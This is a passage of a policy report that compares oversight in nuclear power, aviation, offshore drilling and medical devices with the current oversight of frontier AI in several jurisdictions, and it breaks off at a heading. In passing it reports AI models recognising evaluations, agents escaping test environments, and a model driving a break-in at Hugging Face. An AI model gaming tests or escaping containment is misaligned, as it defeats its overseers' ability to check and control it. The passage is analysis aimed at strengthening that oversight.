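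The Gujarat audits also had a weakness that resembles a problem with AI tests. Plant managers knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their cleaning equipment that day and switch it off afterwards. Unannounced visits are a good way to prevent this in factories, but they don't work on a model that can recognise a test from its contents. The developer may not know that the model is doing so.

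The other studies could all measure something close to the harm itself, such as injuries or missing money, but the worst AI accidents would be too rare for that. If each of five developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be about one catastrophe every 20 years. If inspections reduced that risk by 9%, as they did injuries in California, the average gap would grow to about 22 years, and nobody could tell from the accident record whether inspection was working.

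Overseers would have to rely on more frequent events, such as security breaches, unauthorised actions by AI agents or failed safeguards. These events are useful only if they have the same causes as the disasters that matter most. Otherwise an overseer could get very good at preventing minor incidents while learning little about major ones.

One advantage of a small industry is that an AI inspectorate could examine every frontier developer every year, so audits could be certain to happen, as in Olken's study. Inspectors with thousands of workplaces have to choose which to visit. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal safety programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. But a guaranteed inspection helps less when it comes too late. A Gujarat plant that cheated could still clean up the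 following season, but a developer cannot take back a dangerous model's weights after publishing them.

### Private auditors with public powers behind them

The results from Gujarat and the PCAOB support public rules for private auditors more than they support a dedicated regulator. In both cases, private firms still did the audits, but someone else changed their incentives. For AI, a small public office could license auditors, assign them, pay them from a levy on developers and have others repeat some of their tests. The office could sit within an existing agency and would not need enough experts to assess every model itself.

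The office would still need the backing of a body with the power to enforce. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up under the threat of losing their electricity, and the PCAOB can bar an auditor from working for public companies. If an AI auditor finds a dangerous model and no public body can order the developer to stop, better incentives for the auditor will make the report more honest but may not change what the developer does.

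Who runs the system also matters. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money, and they had no reason to favour the plants. A government that assigned AI evaluators might be under pressure to choose lenient ones, or might itself be lenient for the same reasons as state bank supervisors. Duflo and colleagues followed their reform for only two years and warn that the people repeating the readings could eventually have colluded with the auditors.

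The workplace study and Olken's audits are better evidence for inspection by public employees, which is feasible because there are so few developers. A government could also combine public and private testing, although delegating public checks to private parties has caused problems before, as in aircraft certification.

None of these studies compares private auditors under good rules with public inspectors who have the same skills and powers, so we cannot tell from them which would assess frontier models better. A government could start to find out by having both groups examine some of the same models, including a few with planted faults, and comparing what each group missed.

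## Case studies from nuclear power, aviation, offshore drilling and medical devices

In each of the four cases below, a public authority overseeing a hazardous industry left part of the work to companies or private bodies. The arrangements differed, and serious failures occurred in three of the cases.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The United States already had a dedicated nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The industry's safety practices were nonetheless appalling, according to Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main scholarly account of what changed afterwards. President Carter's panel on the accident recommended an industry safety body, and the utilities formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model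 May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

INPO sends teams to inspect how each plant operates. By 2011 it was covering 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The teams include staff on loan from other nuclear utilities. INPO gives each plant a confidential numerical grade. Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributed the force of these assessments to factors including tough language, follow-up, pressure from the rest of the industry and higher or lower insurance rates.

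INPO and the NRC both set standards, monitor plants and assess them. The NRC's rules are legally binding, and it stations its own inspectors at the plants. The NRC has control and can order a plant to shut down, but a utility can challenge such an order at a hearing and then in court. The two organizations also overlap on staff attitudes. The NRC issued a policy statement on safety culture in 2011, and INPO published guidance on it in 2013, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

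According to Rees, INPO succeeded partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every utility, so each had a reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country. There were also few enough utilities for their chief executives to know one another and be embarrassed by a bad grade. The NRC backed INPO and could punish a company that ignored its peers.

The utility that ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania dealt with problems found by the industry's own inspectors only after the federal regulator shut the plant down. The inspectors, from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had criticised the plant for years. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then told the utility that its senior management was at fault, and the top executives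 soon left.

It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to the later improvement. Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how the system worked but weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the accident also brought more regulation and stronger enforcement, until Congress targeted them in the 1990s. Some of the praise comes from INPO's own leaders, who described the transformation to the commission investigating the 2010 oil spill, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports. Outsiders cannot check INPO's confidential grades against the plants' records. The case is therefore good evidence for combining an industry body with a strong regulator, but not for relying on the industry body alone.

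Frontier AI has even fewer firms, and a disaster at one developer would probably hurt the others. But American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so a utility lost nothing by helping its neighbour run a reactor better. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO might have to hire its own permanent testers, which would weaken the peer pressure that made INPO work.

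### Boeing's checks on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

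The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, but Boeing employees had done most of the checking. American law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's staff to act on its behalf, and the FAA had done so for more than 50 years. In principle, the company's engineers handle familiar, low-risk parts while the agency keeps the new and safety-critical ones. On the MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

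MCAS was both new and safety-critical. The FAA at first reserved the right to review it, but late in the process the agency handed the final approval back to Boeing, as Insurance Journal (2020) reports. By then Boeing's staff knew several things that might have changed the decision:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
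- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might require more certification work and pilot training.
- In early 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.
- Also in 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about false sensor readings and repeated activation. Both later contributed to the crashes.

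Four of the authorised employees knew about the simulator test, and one had agreed to the 2013 plan. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that they told the FAA, and the employee who had concerns in 2016 did not tell the FAA either. In several of these cases, no rule required them to. They also had reasons to stay quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

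The FAA could not easily notice what Boeing had left out. It relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes to an aircraft, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (AIN, 2021) reports that Boeing also did not submit certification documents about its changes to MCAS. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess Boeing's certification plans properly (AIN, 2019). FAA engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the first crash, when some of them received their first full explanation of how the software worked.

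The FAA lacked information, but its managers also sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, as they did over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of the FAA's aircraft certification staff thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Returning every task to the agency would not have helped if managers then ignored what its engineers found.

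The standards were also inadequate. The FAA let parts of the MAX meet older rules because the aircraft was a new version of a 1967 design. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that this process worked for individual changes but handled their combined effects poorly. They warned that compliance with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety". The Department of Transportation's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process.

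The FAA kept control throughout but was slow to use it. After the Lion Air crash, it told pilots how to respond to the problem and let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. Passengers benefited because several authorities could each stop flights in their own territory. The FAA had been lenient with Boeing before. In 2015 it settled 13 enforcement investigations for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing broke its promises. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had broken some of those promises and that the FAA had not imposed the extra penalties.

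Other bodies did most of the reviewing, which is partly why so much is known about the case. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review, and that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could return to service. The FAA itself decided whether Boeing's design changes complied with the rules, instead of delegating those decisions again (HSToday). It recertified the aircraft in November 2020.

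The FAA's practice of delegating certification work to manufacturers had a good record before the 737 MAX. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and in 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined whether poor communication had concealed how much MCAS had changed, and took no position on whether delegation was a good idea. The House report is harsher, but Democratic staff wrote it and examined only Boeing's delegation programme. The House report, the inspector general and the foreign regulators agree on the main point, that the FAA did not understand a system it had certified. A proposal for an AI agency modelled on the FAA should therefore specify which tests the agency's own staff would always do.

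### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began the worst offshore oil spill in American history. The responsible regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), a specialised agency in the Interior Department. It wrote the safety rules, inspected rigs, approved drilling plans and could order work to stop. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars from them for the government.

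President Obama appointed a commission to investigate, led by former senator Bob Graham and former EPA head William Reilly. Graham said that revenue had consistently taken priority over safety and that the regulators were "consistently outmatched", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The commission also found that the agency's 2009 budget was lower in real terms than in 1984, although companies were by then drilling in much deeper and more dangerous water.

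An agency that cannot keep up tends to leave the difficult decisions to the companies. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had left critical aspects of drilling to the industry. The crew misread a pressure test that should have shown whether cement had sealed the well, and MMS had no rule requiring the test or explaining how to interpret it. The industry had therefore taken over part of both standard-setting and assessment, although the law assigned both to MMS and nobody had formally delegated them.

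The rig had also gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job, and company managers were on board to mark the record when the rig exploded. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council explain that large accidents often have causes unrelated to those that workplace safety programmes target.

Reilly called the disaster "almost the inevitable result" of years of complacency in industry and government (AAPG Explorer). Randall Luthi, who ran MMS from 2007 to 2009, countered that the record did not support claims of an industry-wide problem, since companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf of Mexico, including 14,000 in deep water, without a similar accident (Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel*). We can't tell from his figures whether the agency was the reason such accidents were rare.

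The government responded by splitting the agency. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar first reorganised it under a new name, but Graham and Reilly objected that its divisions still reported to the same senior official. The department moved revenue collection to a separate office in 2010, and the next year it put leasing and safety enforcement in different bureaus. All three remained in the Interior Department. *Deep Water* (2011), the report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, had proposed making the safety regulator more independent than this.

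Its members also wanted the industry to create a safety body like INPO to supplement government oversight. Reilly had said during the investigation that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. The industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies. INPO does not lobby, and Ellis considered its independence from its members essential.

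Separating safety from revenue removes only one kind of financial conflict. MMS collected money for the Treasury, whereas other regulators depend on industry fees to pay their own staff. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees fund 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports back on how it spends them. An AI regulator could avoid both problems if it had no duty to promote the industry and Congress set any levy on developers without negotiating with them.

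### PIP breast implants and Europe's private certifiers

The EU leaves much of medical device approval to certifiers called notified bodies, most of them private. A national authority authorises each one, and manufacturers choose and pay their own certifier, which can be in another member state. The certifier examines the manufacturer's quality controls and, for high-risk devices, the design documents. Its certificate allows the manufacturer to sell throughout the EU.

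Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants, chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany as its certifier. The approved design specified medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV did not test the gel in finished implants, and it announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the evidence. The French regulator sent its own inspectors in March 2010 after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. The inspectors found the unapproved silicone, and the regulator took the implants off the market. By common estimates, about 300,000 women around the world had received them. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

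In this case, EU law set the standard, TÜV did the routine monitoring and assessment, and national regulators could order a product off the market. The system responded quickly once the French regulator knew about the fraud, but it took years for the regulator to find out. The FDA had already inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and warned the company of serious faults in how it made saline-filled implants, but that apparently did not lead anyone in Europe to test the silicone ones.

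TÜV depended on PIP's fees, a conflict of interest similar to that of the auditors in Gujarat. But there is less evidence that TÜV knowingly ignored problems, and it said that PIP had deceived it too. The law also required little of TÜV. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a company's business records. It had to investigate only when it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A purchase ledger showing how little medical-grade silicone PIP was buying could have provided that evidence, but TÜV had no general duty to examine one.

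In 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years. It also arranged for experts from the Commission and other member states to help assess the certifiers. A new medical device regulation, which took effect in May 2021, made unannounced visits compulsory, though only once every five years, and required certifiers to test samples. It also limited how many years in a row the same lead auditor could visit a manufacturer, and let expert panels comment on some of the riskiest devices before certification.

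Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. The stricter rules also left fewer certifiers. Those that remained could not process all the applications in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices. A government that licenses AI auditors could have the same problem if it sets high requirements before enough auditors can meet them. It might then have to choose between delaying models and relaxing its rules.

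### Comparing the cases

| Function | Nuclear power after 1979 | 737 MAX | Offshore drilling before 2010 | PIP implants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | NRC for the legal minimum, INPO for good practice: held | FAA: missed the combined effect of changes | MMS: left gaps for companies to fill | EU law: asked too little of certifiers |
| Monitoring | INPO and NRC inspectors: held | Mostly Boeing's staff: failed | MMS: too few resources | TÜV: failed because PIP hid the evidence |
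| Assessment | INPO and NRC: held | Mostly Boeing's staff: failed | MMS: lacked the expertise | TÜV: failed |
| Control | NRC: held | FAA: acted late | MMS: had the power but not the knowledge to use it well | French regulator: worked once it knew |
| Review | NRC hearings and courts: little tested | Inspector general, Congress and foreign experts: worked after the crashes | Presidential commission: worked after the spill | Courts: took years |

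These results do not favour either a dedicated regulator or self-regulation. MMS failed despite being a dedicated regulator, and INPO seems to have succeeded as an industry body. The nuclear case differs in that the public authority could find things out for itself. The NRC had inspectors at the plants and did not depend on INPO to tell it that operators were asleep. The FAA depended on Boeing to point out what was new, and MMS often lacked the expertise to question the companies. The French regulator discovered PIP's fraud soon after it sent its own inspectors.

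A regulator can also lose this ability gradually. As it delegates more work, its own engineers get less practice, and the best of them may leave for the companies that now do the more interesting work. Eventually the agency may not know enough to decide which work it should keep. An AI overseer could guard against this by always doing some tests of every kind itself, even when a developer or private auditor could do them more cheaply.

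Random rechecks would help but would not be enough. If the FAA had repeated a random 20% of Boeing's 79 delegated tasks, it would have had an 80% chance of missing any particular one. Those odds may deter false reports from an auditor who files hundreds of readings a year, but they are poor protection against a single fatal mistake in a new design. The overseer therefore also has to examine every feature that could cause a disaster. It needs a way to find those features without relying on the company's list, such as access to internal test results and a legal duty on employees to report dangerous features.

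Competition may also be part of the explanation. Boeing was trying to keep up with a new Airbus model, and managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The nuclear utilities faced much less competitive pressure. Frontier developers are in a position closer to Boeing's, which is a reason to expect employees who test models on a regulator's behalf to feel the same pressure to stay quiet.

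Four cases are too few to separate the effect of competition from the effect of a regulator's knowledge. They are also a biased sample, because three are famous for ending in disaster, the fourth began with a disaster, and quiet successes go unrecorded. Many delegated approvals may have been as good as the FAA's own, and the airlines' safety record suggests most were at least good enough.

Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. A handful of messages about MCAS stand out in the roughly 600,000 pages that the House committee collected, but somebody at the FAA in 2016 would have seen them among many other concerns that came to nothing. A fairer test of delegation would compare a large number of certification tasks, some kept by the agency and some delegated, and count the defects found later in each group. The comparison would have to allow for the agency keeping the riskier tasks,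 or delegation would look safer than it is.

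## Who holds each oversight function over frontier AI under current law

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could put its own inspectors in a power plant, judge what they found and shut the plant down. The closest equivalent for frontier AI is the European Commission's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. American and British officials mostly depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, although in June the US government forced two models off the market without a law written for that purpose.

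In December 2026 the five functions were in these hands:

| Jurisdiction | Standard-setting | Monitoring | Assessment | Control | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act and a code of practice; developers choose many of the thresholds | AI Office, which can demand information | Developers and their outside testers; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Court of Justice |
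| US federal government | The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold; companies write their own internal standards | No general duty to report; developers may offer access | Government testers, if the developer agrees; auditors hired by the companies | No power designed for AI models; the Commerce Department has used export controls | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| US states | Statutes require safety frameworks, which developers write | California's emergency office; New York from January 2027 | Developers; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | No approval before release; penalties afterwards | Courts |
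| United Kingdom | Existing regulators, each for its own field | AI Security Institute, by agreement | AI Security Institute, by agreement | Nobody, for a model as such | Courts, once a regulator has acted |
| China | Central government rules and national standards | Cyberspace Administration, through compulsory filings | Developers, whose assessments officials check | The Cyberspace Administration can keep a public service from launching | Administrative appeal or a court |

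### The AI Office's powers on paper

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on those with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the usual American threshold, so more models qualify. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

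Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can now request documents and information from a provider. If that information is insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can then request access to the model, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

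Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it under *Article 101* up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

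A developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the release goes ahead unless somebody acts to stop it. In the water-utility case, the office would have thirty days to learn of the finding, demand the test results, consult the board and finish its own evaluation. The Commission might be able to restrict the model sooner, because Article 93 explicitly requires an evaluation only for measures that reduce a systemic risk. But it would then have to defend its decision with less evidence.

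Review is the clearest part of the EU system. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to *Recital 169*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, it can also review every other decision the Commission takes under the Act. A court challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, so a recalled model would normally stay off the market during the case unless the judges ordered otherwise.

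### What the code leaves to developers

The Act states its duties in general terms, and a code of practice fills in some of the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies with the Act in another way. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

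Christoph points out that the Commission has promised more trust to companies that sign the code and told others to expect more questions. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. This makes the code stronger than the chemical industry's original Responsible Care programme, which had no explicit sanctions.

But developers still do much of the standard-setting. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies still take positions on what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. The law does not require them to disclose that these positions are choices. If this argument is right, the AI Office can more easily check whether a developer followed its own standard than whether the standard was good enough.

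The Act's coverage of models still in testing is also unclear. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the Commission rejects this. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a narrower answer from a Commission official, who said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

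On that reading, the Commission's authority starts after the escape, too late to prevent it. The Commission might still argue that the developer should have foreseen the risk. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the summer's incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The companies may challenge that argument in court.

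### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

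In October the Commission took up the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had left their test environments, and on 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A legal power to demand information is of limited use if the company does not have that information.

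According to Bloomberg's sources, by 4 December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So the Commission had not yet used its powers to evaluate, restrict or fine in this case.

Four months of questions is not unusual for the Commission. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. That pace is slow for a frontier model, though it might be acceptable for a platform's advertising records.

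Staffing also limits the AI Office. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The New Indian Express put the total at about 125 in October. The Commission had announced 38 additional people in July, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The office can also call on 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

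The EU's access to a model for testing may depend on the US government as well as the developer. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US imposed export controls, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express. A US order barring all foreigners from using a model would presumably also bar the AI Office's testers. The developer could then face US penalties if it gave them access and an EU fine if it refused.

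### Voluntary testing in Washington

President Trump set out the federal arrangement on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had provided for 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

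The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. The NSA could therefore learn from its tests that a model can break into water utilities and still have no power under the order to delay its release. A model dangerous only in biology might not qualify for testing, because the threshold is based on cyber capability.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets. The public cannot check the rules because the White House decided not to publish the framework for implementing the order (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

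CAISI, the government's AI testing body, has separate agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. AI Law Wiki (2026) dates the three newer agreements to 5 May. The executive order does not name CAISI and has the NSA decide the thresholds. The government therefore has at least two bodies to test the same models, and neither can require developers to submit them.

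### Control through export law

Ten days after the order ruled out licensing, the government found a way to stop a model through export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered any export or foreign transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department relaxed the controls on 30 June (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

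On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. Officials approved a broad launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the government now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. He thinks a scheme is voluntary "in name only" when the government can punish a company for refusing.

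The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and deeply distrusts Trump, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the think tank's case. The two episodes show that officials can control a company by making a request, as long as the company believes an order might follow, though they don't prove that every developer now needs permission.

Judicial review is the weakest part of this arrangement. The executive order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions under it from the usual federal statute on judicial review, so companies have much narrower grounds for challenging them. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure and access to the courts when it does.

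The federal government has therefore exercised more control than the EU, under fewer legal limits. The EU has the clearer procedure but has not yet tried to stop a model.

### The accord and its December deadlines

Under the voluntary accord of 29 September, each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text. The auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", a narrower task than judging whether the model is safe, and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The auditor reports to the board committee, with no mention of a public authority.

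Trump's officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into other computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

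The auditors should be in place a month before the minimum standards are due, so during that month each auditor may have only the client's existing policies to check against. The standards could also differ between companies, which would make it hard to compare audits.

The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into laws later. A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report would be due around the start of February, just after the companies' last deadline.

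### State laws and compulsory reports

Some states require reports that are voluntary at the federal level. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

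The last duty applies to a stage that the EU's Act may not cover, but the developer writes the summary itself. The office that receives it is known mainly for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, not for testing software. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million. Fines in the EU can reach 3%.

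New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on assessment by requiring annual independent audits, starting in 2028. In California, SB 813 provides for private verification organisations that the state would approve, and AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors. Neither scheme was operating in December 2026.

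None of the state laws in force requires a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' federal funding. Rubin, Gass and colleagues expect this effort to face legal obstacles. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

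### Expertise without powers in Britain

The British government chose distributed oversight in a 2023 white paper. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to apply five common principles in their own fields. A central team in government would look for new risks and for gaps between the regulators. The white paper proposed no AI regulator and no immediate legislation.

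Later that year the government created what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and publishes research. Developers give it access by agreement. It cannot demand access to a model, set a binding standard or stop a release. No existing regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model until somebody uses the model in that regulator's field.

According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the institute started with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million of its European counterpart, the AI Office, and at least two people had left the AI Office for the institute by 2025. The two bodies have different jobs, so their budgets are only roughly comparable, but the EU's legal powers did not guarantee it the better-funded testers.

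In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. A regulator could take over the institute's staff and give them the powers they lack. But developers that now share information freely might become more guarded if the people testing their models could also penalise them.

### Prior checks in China

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules from 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In practice, officials can block a launch by refusing the filing.

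Much of this checking concerns political content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model cannot attack a water system. China has strong control over public release, but these rules leave internal use largely to the developer because they exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public.

### Who would learn about the water utilities?

No jurisdiction in the table requires developers to get outside approval before training a frontier model or using one internally. Before release, CAISI, the NSA, the British institute and private auditors may all examine the same model, but each may have to rely on the developer for access. Developers largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, even where a law requires them to put that limit in writing.

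Suppose the developer in the water-utility case is Californian and has signed both the EU's code and the White House accord. Its testers discover the danger thirty days before release. A test result is probably not a critical safety incident under California's law, so the 15-day deadline would not apply. The code requires a report on the model to the AI Office, but generally only by the time of release. The company's auditor may be checking only whether its controls work as planned. CAISI or the British institute might find the danger if the developer gave them the model early enough.

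Officials who did learn of it in time could act in two main ways. The European Commission could try to restrict the model in the EU, and the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one in June. But a letter about exports would not stop the developer's American staff from running the model internally with the same network connection that made it dangerous in the test.

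## How oversight worked in the AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI had not released the model that drove the July break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody outside the company had to approve the tests during which it happened. OpenAI's own staff therefore had the first chances to stop it. Victims, outside investigators and governments became involved afterward, sometimes months later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

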